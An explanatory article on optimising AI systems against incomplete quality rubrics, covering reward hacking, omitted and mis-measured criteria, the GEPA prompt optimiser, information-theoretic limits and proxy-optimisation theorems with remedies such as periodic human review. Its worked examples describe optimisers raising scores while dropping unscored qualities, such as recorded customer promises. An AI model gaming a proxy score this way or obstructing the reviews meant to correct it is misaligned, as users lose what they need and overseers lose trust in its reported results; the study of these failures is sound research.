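# Optimising against incomplete quality criteria, and finding the criteria that are missing

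## Scores, criteria and what they leave out

A program can optimise an AI system automatically by changing something, checking whether the outputs improved, and keeping the change if they did. The check has to produce a numerical score. Scoring is easy when a task has a right answer, as a sum does. For a summary, a report or medical advice, someone first has to write down what counts as good, and people who write such criteria leave things out. Researchers study what happens to the qualities missing from the criteria when a program optimises the score, and how people or machines can find them.

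### From criteria to a number

A *criterion* is one stated requirement for an output, such as "the summary has at most 100 words". A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, weighted by importance. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an unspoken sense of good work into standards that different graders can apply. Some of the rubrics they survey consist of a few broad dimensions, each given a mark. Others are "atomic", meaning that every item is a yes-or-no question.

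The grader is often another language model, which researchers call a *judge*, or a *verifier* when it checks an output against each criterion in a rubric separately. A *rubric-free judge* reads two outputs and picks the better one overall, without a list of criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual arithmetic. For each criterion the verifier returns a verdict g, which is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. With positive weights w, the score is the share of the total weight that the output has earned:

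score = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A rubric may also give negative weights to things an output should avoid, and the output earns the weight by avoiding them. The score is between 0 and 1 with or without negative weights.

That number is a *proxy score*, a stand-in for what people actually want, which nobody can compute directly. An *optimiser* is any procedure that proposes changes and keeps those that raise the proxy score. *Reward hacking* happens when the proxy score goes up but the results get further from what people want. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way. This definition doesn't require the optimiser to intend to cheat.

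### A system that summarises support calls

Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise its customer-support calls, so that the next employee to open a case doesn't have to listen to the recording. The team writes three criteria for scoring the summaries. Accuracy has weight 3 and is met if the summary states nothing that the call contradicts. Brevity has weight 1 and is met if the summary has at most 100 words. Format also has weight 1 and is met if the summary has three bullet points, one each for the problem, the action and the status. A summary that meets the accuracy and format criteria but is too long scores 4/5, or 0.8.

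An *omitted quality* is something users care about that no criterion in the score refers to. For example, a customer rings about a kettle that arrived cracked. The employee orders a replacement, promises that it will come by Friday, and says the company will refund the delivery charge if it doesn't. One summary of the call includes the promise, while another gives only the cracked kettle, the replacement order and the open case. Both score 1 because they are true, short and in three bullets. If the kettle hasn't come by Saturday and the customer rings again, an employee who has only the second summary won't know about the promise. The omitted quality here is "records what the customer was promised".

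This gap is easy to leave, but engineers at Airbnb avoided it. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a summariser that the company's support staff use. One of the summariser's criteria is "agent commitment", meaning explicit promises and intended follow-up actions.

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a guide from OpenAI, describes an optimisation loop with a fixed list of criteria. The loop rewrites the prompt of a system that summarises pharmaceutical documents, and four graders score the results. The first measures what share of the chemical names in the source appear in the summary. The second gives full marks for a length within 20 per cent of 100 words, the third computes the similarity between summary and source, and the fourth is a judge that marks how well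 the summary preserves important technical facts. The loop stops when the combined score passes a target, such as 0.8. If the attempts run out first, it alerts an engineer. A summary that satisfies all four graders but lacks something a regulator needs would not trigger an alert.

### Three ways to push the score up

Very different methods can be used to optimise the same score. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers called weights (unrelated to the weights in a rubric), and *reinforcement learning* adjusts them to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) formulates a version in which training maximises the expected rubric score minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

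An optimiser can also generate several outputs for one task and select the one with the highest score, without changing the model. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work in which a verifier compared 16 candidate patches for each software task against a rubric and selected the best.

*Prompt optimisation* automatically rewrites the text that tells a model what to do, without changing the model's weights. *Workflow refinement* revises the system's steps and tools as well as its prompts. Biddulph and Carroll stress that working on text has the practical advantage that people can read it. If an optimised prompt for the support summariser contained the line "leave out anything about future events", an engineer who read the prompt would see it, whereas the same tendency in a model's weights would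 show only in its outputs.

### GEPA, step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimiser that also appears in experiments on omitted qualities. It starts with a system that has a plain prompt, along with example tasks, a metric that scores each output from 0 to 1, and a budget of runs (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *GEPA*). It sets some of the tasks aside for validation, then repeats the following steps.

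1. The optimiser takes a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the original one, and runs the system on a small batch of tasks (three, in their experiments).
2. A second language model receives the current prompt, a record of the runs, the scores, and any text that the grader produced along the way, such as a list of failed criteria.
3. The second model works out which instructions helped or hurt, and proposes a rewrite.
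4. The system runs again on the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score does not rise, the optimiser drops the rewrite. If it does, the optimiser scores the new prompt on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.
5. The optimiser picks the prompt from which the next rewrite will start.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

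The fifth step needs some explanation. An optimiser that always continues from the best prompt so far tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA therefore finds the top-scoring prompts for each validation task separately and discards any that another prompt dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every task and better on some. It draws the next parent at random from those that remain, with better odds for a prompt that leads on more tasks. Here is how that might look for the support summariser, with invented scores:

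| Prompt | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 |

Prompt C has the best average, so GEPA would return it if the budget ran out now. But C doesn't have the best score on any single call, so the next rewrite starts from A or B, with equal probability.

The second model receives the calls and summaries as well as the scores, and Agrawal and colleagues also allow for written comments from human graders. So it could well detect that a promise is missing and add a line about promises to the prompt. But step 4 compares scores, and a summary gets no points for recording a promise. The new line therefore survives only if it happens to improve accuracy, brevity or format, or arrives in the same rewrite as something that does. If it makes the summaries longer, it may well lower the score.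 The limitation applies beyond GEPA, and there is a proof that a score does not register qualities it omits.

### Omission and mis-measurement

A score can also be wrong about a quality that its criteria do cover. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of both this fault and omission. A user wants a Total column added to one sheet of a workbook and the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric has three criteria: the column exists, the totals are right, and no other sheet is modified. One attempt fills the column with formulas, while another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. Only the formulas will update when somebody later edits the sales figures, but the rubric omits this quality, so the two attempts tie.

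A third attempt gets the formulas right but restyles a header on another sheet. The criterion leaves open whether restyling counts as modifying, so the verdict depends on the judge. This is *mis-measurement*, where the rubric does refer to what the user cares about but the score may still be wrong.

Other researchers make much the same distinction under other names. Gerek and colleagues treat a rubric as a sample from the full population of requirements that a task entails, which nobody ever writes out. They call the discrepancy between the sample and the population "item-sampling error", and the gap between a judge's verdict and the truth about a criterion "rating error". Item-sampling error also includes criteria that do not belong in the rubric, so it is somewhat broader than omission. Mahmoud and colleagues separate "rubric-design limitations" from "verifier failure". Aich, Qi and colleagues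 (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list missing criteria as one of nine ways a rubric can fail, and connect it to an old concern in testing theory that a test may under-represent the content it is meant to cover. They object to the habit of assessing rubrics by downstream results, such as agreement between judges, because it confuses the quality of the rubric with the quality of the judge.

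Confusing mis-measurement with a missing criterion matters because the two need different fixes. Clearer wording or a more capable judge can reduce mis-measurement, but a recorded promise will still earn no points if the rubric has no criterion for it.

The same quality can be missing from one system's criteria and included in another's but at risk of being mis-measured. Airbnb's list included commitments, so the risk there was mis-measurement. Wu and colleagues compared their model judge with an expert auditor on 522 cases. On the commitment criterion, the judge had an accuracy of 96.5 per cent, but a precision of only 0.389 and a recall of 0.583. These figures are consistent only if the verdict being counted is rare, presumably the verdict that a summary misstated or omitted a commitment. If so, most of the failures the judge flagged were not real, and it missed about four in ten of the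 real ones. Human annotators had lower precision and recall than the judge.

Broad criteria blur the distinction between a missing criterion and a mis-measured one. If the support team had written "contains everything important", that criterion would arguably have covered promises, and a judge that passed a summary omitting a promise would have mis-measured the criterion. The fourth of the graders in the OpenAI guide, which refers to "important technical facts", is similarly broad. Such a criterion is a sensible safety net, but a person or model still has to recognise that a given fact is important.

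### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of incomplete criteria often merge three questions: whether the optimisation loop can detect the omitted quality, whether optimisation damages it, and who or what can discover it.

If the answer to the first question is no, the second is still open. In the support example, shorter summaries may score better, leading the optimiser to a prompt that keeps only the problem, the action and the status, and so leaves out promises. Or accuracy may improve when the model quotes the employee's own words about next steps, in which case promises appear in the summaries by luck. The score rises in both cases, so someone watching only the score couldn't tell which had happened.

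It also leaves open who might find the gap. The customer who rings back on Saturday finds it. A supervisor who checks twenty summaries against their recordings might find it too, as might a second program that examines something other than the score. Hasanbeig and colleagues, for example, call a rubric incomplete when attempts differ materially on a point that no criterion addresses, and they search for such points by comparing the attempts with one another. Someone must then decide whether the difference matters. Using fixed numbers instead of formulas plainly matters, but a different shade of blue in the header row probably doesn't.

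Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A proof can settle the question of detection for every loop that meets its assumptions, and a mathematical model can show under what conditions optimisation does harm, but neither shows how often those conditions hold. Controlled experiments can fix a rubric, optimise against it, and measure what happens to qualities outside it. But the experimenters must know which qualities to measure, whereas a real team doesn't know which quality it has omitted. Reports from systems in use show what goes wrong outside the laboratory, but they seldom isolate the cause, and companies choose which ones to publish. Studies of people who write criteria can show whether they know in advance what they want or work it out as they look at outputs. Trials of remedies mostly test periodic review by people and *learned criteria*, which a machine derives from comparisons,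 comments, examples or failures. The most informative trials start from a list of known omissions, count how many the remedy recovers, and measure the resources it uses.

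## Why a fixed score cannot reveal a quality it omits

A score built from a list of criteria depends on an output only through the verdicts on those criteria. Write g(y) for the verdicts on an output y (in the support-call example, on accuracy, brevity and format), and s for the formula that turns them into a number. Then for any two outputs y and y′:

if g(y) = g(y′), then s(g(y)) = s(g(y′))

Two summaries that do equally well on every listed criterion get the same score, whatever else they contain. This is almost true by definition, but its consequence for a whole optimisation run is less obvious.

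### Two companies, one run

Suppose two companies set up the same summariser, with the same starting prompt, example calls and rubric. At one company, the people who read the summaries answer follow-up calls, so they need to know what their colleagues promised. At the other, the readers work in billing and don't need that information.

Both optimisers start by running the same prompt on the same calls and get the same summaries and scores. The model that rewrites the prompt therefore receives the same material at both companies and proposes the same change. The new prompt also scores the same at both, so either both optimisers keep it or both drop it. Every later step matches in the same way, and the two runs end with the same prompt. Language models choose words partly at random, so real runs would differ by chance, but each possible run would be as likely at one company as at the other,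 so nobody could tell from the run alone which company it came from.

A judge may not follow its criteria strictly. It might rate a summary as more accurate because mentioning a promise makes the summary look thorough, in which case promises would affect the score. The argument still holds, because the same judge would make the same mistake at both companies.

Here are invented figures for 100 calls, each containing one promise. The last column adds a fourth criterion to the rubric, "records what the customer was promised", with weight 2.

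| Prompt | Accurate | Short enough | Right format | Score | Promises recorded | Value to the follow-up team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 100% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Alternative | 90% | 80% | 100% | 0.90 | 20% | 0.70 |
| No-future | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | 5% | 0.69 |

The Original and Alternative prompts get the same score, although one records more than four times as many promises as the other. The No-future prompt adds the line "leave out anything about future events" to the Original. This brings every summary under 100 words and raises the score to 0.94, so the optimiser accepts it. The value of the summaries to the follow-up team drops from 0.90 to 0.69, which makes this reward hacking for that team, but it is a real improvement for the billing team, which wants only what the rubric lists.

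Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a more general result that covers mis-measurement as well as omission. In their model, a "corruption function" turns the true reward of each situation into the reward the agent observes. Every true reward function has a mirror image, which gives 0.1 where the original gives 0.9, and a suitable corruption function can make the observed rewards identical. The agent then behaves the same way in both worlds, so the more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other. In the worst case, any agent's shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true reward is at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

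That theorem makes the extreme assumption that any corruption is possible. But Everitt and colleagues also construct cases in which at most two situations have corrupted rewards, and the agent knows corruption is possible and tries to allow for it. With ten situations at risk of corruption, such an agent can settle permanently on a situation worth 0.1 per step when another is worth 1. Knowing that a score may be faulty doesn't help much without some evidence of where it is faulty.

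### The limit in terms of information

The argument also has a compact form in information theory. Let U stand for what users want, s for the scoring procedure, and K for everything the optimiser starts with, including its language models, the first prompt and the example calls. Let P be the prompt that comes out. The loop computes P from s and K, plus random choices that have nothing to do with users. So:

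I(U; P | s, K) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that someone who already has s and K learns nothing more from the finished prompt about what users want. Suppose half of all companies resemble the one with the follow-up team, and neither the rubric nor the starting materials favour either kind. After ten thousand scored summaries, the chance that a given company is of that kind is still one half.

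The finished prompt may still reflect a great deal about users, because the people who wrote the criteria knew them well. Optimisation uses that knowledge but can't add to it. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal never increases the information it carries about its source.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the inequality one stage earlier, to the people who provide feedback. What people want shapes their judgement, and their judgement shapes the feedback they express, so the feedback can't carry more information than the narrower of the two links lets through. From this Cao derives a minimum error. Suppose users might want any one of 16 equally likely things, each calling for a different answer, and the feedback carries at most one bit about which. Any learner then gets the answer wrong at least half the time:

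1 − (1 + 1) / log₂ 16 = 1/2

Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot beat this bound. That is right when the extra labels all reflect the same limited judgement, as they would if the company applied its three criteria to another thousand calls, but a fourth criterion would add new information.

Some feedback responds only faintly to a quality. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers two worlds that differ only on a small share of tasks. On those tasks, people's comparisons lean slightly towards one answer in the first world and towards the other in the second. The number of comparisons a learner needs to tell the worlds apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the lean. If one answer wins 51 per cent of the time instead of 55, the learner needs about 25 times as many comparisons. At exactly 50 per cent, which is the case for an omitted quality, no number is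 enough. Gaikwad also proves that if an outside signal marks the affected tasks, a learner can tell the worlds apart by majority vote, but this still requires the comparisons to lean one way.

Learning a reward from data instead of writing it down doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data.

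### How an omitted quality can get in anyway

The simplest way for an omitted quality to improve is through correlation with a listed one. Suppose a "Quoting" prompt includes an instruction to quote the employee's closing words. Accuracy rises from 90 to 96 per cent, and because employees often end a call with a promise, the share of promises recorded rises from 90 to 98 per cent. The score rises from 0.90 to 0.936, so the optimiser accepts the prompt. But the No-future prompt scores 0.94, so if both are in the pool when the budget runs out, the optimiser returns No-future. A correlation protects an omitted quality only until the optimiser finds a higher-scoring option that lacks it. This is consistent with the argument about the two companies, because the billing team would have got the Quoting prompt too.

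A second route is the optimiser's knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA to exploit what language models have learned from text, which they call "strong language priors". A model trained on a lot of text about customer service may well have learned that promises matter. This knowledge is part of K in the equation above, so it can reach the finished prompt. But it is knowledge about companies in general, and the model would make the same suggestion to the billing team.

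The suggestion must then pass GEPA's acceptance test, which doesn't score whether summaries record promises. Suppose the model adds "always record what the employee promised" to the Original prompt, and the summaries now record every promise. If they also get longer, so that only 70 per cent are short enough, the score falls to 0.88 and the optimiser rejects the rewrite. If their length doesn't change, the score stays at 0.90, and the optimiser still rejects the rewrite because GEPA requires an improvement. The line can still be accepted alongside a change that raises the score, or by luck on a small batch of calls, but a later rewrite that deletes it and makes more summaries short enough will score higher. Experiments on prompt refinement, covered later, measure how often optimisers add unstated criteria in practice.

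The third route is feedback that contains more than the score. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, give the example of a comment that a summary is mostly accurate but "overlooks the main character's motivation". They also calculate how much such detail can help. Imagine a learner that has to find a hidden sequence of five reasoning steps, with ten possibilities for each. Leaving out constant factors, their measure of difficulty is:

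| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | 5 |
| The full correct sequence | 1 |

The gain depends on what the feedback is about. Xu and colleagues point out that learning is impossible when feedback has no connection to the reward, and that a learner can't distinguish between hypotheses that fit all the feedback equally well. If the grader writes only "failed criterion: brevity", it repeats a verdict and adds nothing about promises. A comment such as "this leaves out the Friday delivery promise" would come from the follow-up team's supervisor but not the billing team's, so the two runs would no longer be identical.

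GEPA accepts written comments from a supervisor, although Biddulph and Carroll left written feedback out of most of their runs. But a line the model adds in response to a comment must pass the same acceptance test as any other line, so someone has to turn the comment into a criterion to protect that line.

Adding judges does not necessarily make feedback more informative. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of a situation if it can observe that reward from a vantage point known to be reliable, or from enough vantage points that the reliable ones must outnumber the faulty ones. If at most one is faulty, three are enough. Three judges applying the support rubric wouldn't meet this condition. All three would ignore promises, so their agreement would look reassuring without giving any information about the omission.

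Comparing attempts with one another, as Hasanbeig and colleagues do, could reveal that some summaries record promises and others don't, even when the summaries have the same score. But the comparison would reveal this difference at both companies, though only one of them cares whether summaries record promises.

### The evaluator as a ceiling

Drawing on a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue more broadly in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that every self-improvement loop uses some signal as a substitute for human judgement, and that "the loop's ceiling is exactly the quality of that substitute". They rank these signals from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests that run code, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. The strongest demonstrated improvements tend to come from loops with the most reliable signals, though Chen, Wang and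 Qu call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law".

In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new content per round fell by 55 per cent, but a single verification step in the third round raised it again. This supports the claim that weak signals limit progress, but it doesn't test what happens when a reliable signal omits something.

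The indistinguishability argument adds to the survey by separating an evaluator's reliability from its coverage. A verifier that never made a mistake about accuracy, brevity or format would be as reliable as a proof checker and still give no information about promises. Chen, Wang and Qu recognise that their ranking takes the target as given. They describe "frame lock-in", in which a stable and honest loop keeps pursuing an objective that is no longer the right one. Detecting it takes a viewpoint outside the loop's own criteria, whereas other failures, such as a model's outputs becoming less and less varied, show up in quantities the loop already tracks. Their evidence for frame lock-in is a few scattered cases, but the argument about the two companies shows why no amount of internal monitoring would reveal an omitted quality.

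The argument doesn't support the word "exactly", because it limits what a loop can learn about its users, not how good the outputs can get. The Quoting prompt recorded more promises than the Original even though nobody scored promises. A model's prior knowledge can also improve results beyond what the evaluator measures. We also can't infer from the argument how much results will improve when the evaluator improves by a given amount.

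A-Evolve-Training, an apparent counterexample in the survey, could detect a problem with its development metric because it had a second measure to compare it with. The autonomous system ran the later stages of a language model's training over several weeks without human involvement. When it found that candidates were reaching record values on the development metric without doing any better on an external target, it began to treat high values on that metric as evidence against a candidate. If both measures had omitted the same quality, they could have gone on agreeing while that quality disappeared.

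### Imperfect scores that still rank correctly

An incomplete score can still lead an optimiser to the right choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a score that is wrong by a constant. If a lenient judge adds 0.1 to the score of every summary, the best summary still has the highest score, so an optimiser that picks the highest score chooses the same summary as it would with a perfect judge.

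The same reasoning applies to some omissions. Suppose the company's software automatically copied every promise into the customer's record, whatever the prompt said. The missing criterion would then add the same amount to every prompt's value, so the highest-scoring prompt would also be the best one for the follow-up team. An omission can mislead the optimiser only when the outputs it can reach differ in the omitted quality.

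The method partly determines which outputs are within reach. The argument about the two companies applies equally to changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt, as long as the score is the only feedback about users. Wahi compares the three methods in other respects. Training the weights can make a very rare behaviour common. Selection returns only outputs the unchanged model could already produce, but drawing more candidates makes it more likely to find a rare one that the scorer overrates. A prompt change is easy to undo, but it affects every later input, and a single line may alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

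It is tempting to conclude that the method that moves a model furthest from its original behaviour is the most dangerous. Wahi tests this idea on an invented model with only five possible outputs and two faulty scores:

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
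| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true value is 0.31 at the start. Score 1 is too high for d and e, which are rare. A fully flexible optimiser, standing in for weight training, raises the true value to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 under stronger pressure. Selection reaches 0.68 with a moderate number of candidates and falls towards 0.10 as the number grows. A more restricted optimiser, standing in for prompt rewriting, ends at 0.60 because its limited range keeps it from concentrating on e.

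Score 2 overrates a, the most common output, and the restriction gives no protection in this case. The stand-in for prompt rewriting lowers the true value to 0.04 while raising the score to 0.87, and the other two methods also end with a lower true value than they started with. These are exact calculations on made-up numbers, so they can't show how often real prompts fail, but they do refute a general ranking of the three methods by distance. Wahi proves a narrower ordering: if one method can reach everything another can, its worst possible overestimate is at least as large, though an actual search may never find that worst case.

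An omitted quality is therefore in danger when the changes that raise the score also reduce that quality. In the support example they do, because the rubric rewards brevity and promises add words. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves that, under five assumptions, including limited resources, optimised systems under-invest in unevaluated qualities.

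## A model of when omission does harm, and of remedies

Economists have long studied this kind of under-investment by employees. An employer who pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure may get less of the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled employees who have several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. They illustrated the problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. A teacher on such a contract has reason to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the theory to AI and highlight its conclusion that the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary. Holmstrom (2018) went further in his Nobel lecture, saying that it is typically best to avoid strong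 incentives. His example was the bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

A teacher on a fixed salary still has reasons to teach well, but an optimiser with no score does nothing, so the closest equivalent is to optimise less hard. Whether that is necessary depends on how much optimising at full strength damages the qualities the score omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically.

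### Attributes, a budget and a floor

The model represents the state of the world, s, as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person values. The person's utility U(s) increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

The person gives the optimiser a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The others are "unmentioned attributes", which correspond to omitted qualities. The optimiser changes the world gradually, stays within the budget, and in the long run maximises the proxy. The model assumes nothing else about how it does this.

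By Theorem 1, if the process settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed budget to raise a listed attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The argument requires that the optimiser can always turn freed resources into a higher score. A yes-or-no criterion can violate this requirement. In the support-call example, a summary passes on brevity at 100 words and scores no higher if it is shorter. Once every summary passes, leaving out more promises earns no more points, so the remaining promises may be kept. A criterion such as "the shorter the better" fits the theorem much more closely, because it rewards every further cut.

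### A recommender that improves and then gets worse

Theorem 1 describes only the end of the process. To show what happens before then, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

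The table follows one path through this example. We calculated it ourselves, and to simplify it we kept the two listed attributes equal (both a), the two unlisted ones equal (both c), and all four at zero or above. The budget then becomes a² + c² = 50.

| Each listed attribute (a) | Each unlisted attribute (c) | Proxy (2a) | True utility (2a + 2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
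| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises to 20, the highest value the budget allows, and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern for every choice of two listed attributes, with optimisation eventually leaving utility lower than at the start.

This is because c falls faster as a increases. At the start, a small increase in a reduces c by only about a seventh as much, so the trade is worthwhile. At a = 5 the two amounts are equal. At a = 7, c falls by seven times as much as a rises, but the optimiser continues because the proxy doesn't include the loss in c.

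Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this with a quantity they call *sensitivity*. For each attribute, it is the extra utility from a small increase divided by the extra resources that the increase uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommender example, this equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, the listed attributes have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the unlisted ones about 0.07. By a = 7, these figures have swapped. The designers initially chose the right attributes to improve, but optimising for them eventually made the unlisted attributes the better ones to improve.

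### When the loss has no limit

The loss in the recommender example is modest because no attribute can fall below zero. Theorem 2 covers worlds in which utility can fall much further. If the theorem's condition holds and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising any incomplete proxy takes utility down to or below any given level, however low. This holds for every optimisation method and every choice of listed attributes.

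The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the budget and have utility of at least u is *compact*, which here means it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. The lower bounds don't count for this test.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates the condition with an example. In it, we care about happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a utility of 6. Neth sets the lower bound of beauty at 0, as in the first row below. The other rows apply the same formulas to other lower bounds.

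| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the first row and the last, happiness rises by less than 0.08 and beauty falls by 100. The optimiser makes that trade because any gain in the proxy outweighs any loss outside it.

The condition would fail if the constraint were x + y ≤ 5, utility were x + 2y, and the proxy were y. Each extra unit of y would displace at most one unit of x and add twice as much utility as that unit, no matter how large y became. The proxy would be incomplete but harmless, since maximising it would also maximise utility. Unlimited harm therefore requires that increasing the proxy eventually loses more utility than it adds, either because its gains shrink or because it displaces more of the other attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their condition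 holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and two more technical requirements are met.

Neth has two objections to treating this theorem as the explanation of why incomplete proxies do harm. First, it applies only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. If the happiness example starts at x = 2 and y = 2 with beauty bounded below at 0, optimisation raises utility from 4 to about 4.25. Second, the condition excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. One can compress utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how outcomes rank. The optimiser then reaches the same outcome and the person is still worse off, but the theorem no longer applies.

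Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance", which holds if some unmentioned attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Given Theorem 1, optimisation must then end in a state worse than the starting point. The support example satisfies the condition, because even summaries that met all three listed criteria (accuracy, brevity and format) would be worth only 5/7, or about 0.71, to the follow-up team if they recorded no promises, while those from the Original prompt are worth 0.90.

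This condition suits rubric scores better than Theorem 2 does, because most qualities of a summary have a natural worst value. For example, a share of promises can't fall below zero, so the harm, though real, is limited. Both results describe the long run, as Neth acknowledges, and neither gives the speed at which an optimiser reaches it.

Neth also defines two measures of loss. One compares the final state with the best feasible state, and the other compares it with the starting point. In the recommender example, the losses are 5.9 and 1.9 respectively. It would be worth giving up at most 5.9 units of utility to replace the incomplete proxy with true utility.

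### Freezing some attributes and revising the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then examine several remedies. They keep the compactness condition and add assumptions that amount to smooth trade-offs. As attributes grow, the rate at which utility rises doesn't increase, and the rate at which costs rise doesn't decrease.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the optimiser to change any unlisted attribute. Proposition 2 shows that if the proxy is the true utility function with the unlisted attributes held at their present values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This remedy is safe, but it can prevent any improvement. At the start of the recommender example, the unlisted attributes use 98 of the 100 units of the budget and the listed ones use the other two, so nothing can improve while the unlisted attributes are frozen. If the system had started with a = 1 and c = 6, leaving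 some of the budget unspent, the listed attributes could have risen to 3.74 each and utility from 14 to 19.5.

Freezing also requires knowing which attributes to hold fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the set of unmentioned attributes is presumably large and unknown. Researchers working on "impact minimisation" try to avoid this problem by restricting changes to the world as a whole. The equivalent for a prompt optimiser would be to keep summaries close to the original summaries in every respect that the rubric doesn't score, which leaves open how to measure closeness.

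The second remedy is to have a person review the current state at regular intervals and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off. This does not help against the worst conceivable optimiser, which could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before the first review. By Proposition 3, the only way to guarantee no loss in that case is to switch the optimiser off at once, for a gain of zero.

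Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming an *efficient* optimiser, one that doesn't waste resources. It may reduce content diversity to gain revenue, but it won't reduce diversity without gaining anything. More precisely, it never moves to a state if another feasible state does at least as well on the proxy, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less.

Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing which attributes to list when the optimiser is efficient. The person should list the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and hold the others constant in the proxy's formula. Near the current state, any increase in that proxy then also raises true utility, because the optimiser moves resources from where they are worth less to where they are worth more.

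The guarantee is local, so the person has to keep revising the list. Proposition 4 limits the time between reviews, δ. If the state moves at a speed below ε, it can travel a distance of at most εδ before the next review, and any move of that size must stay within the region where the guarantee holds. In the recommender example, suppose that a rises by 1 per week. A person who reviews the system weekly sees the sensitivities become equal after four weeks and stops at a utility of 20. A person who first looks after six weeks finds a = 7 and a utility of 16, so the optimiser has produced no net gain. A faster optimiser needs more frequent reviews, and it must not obstruct them.

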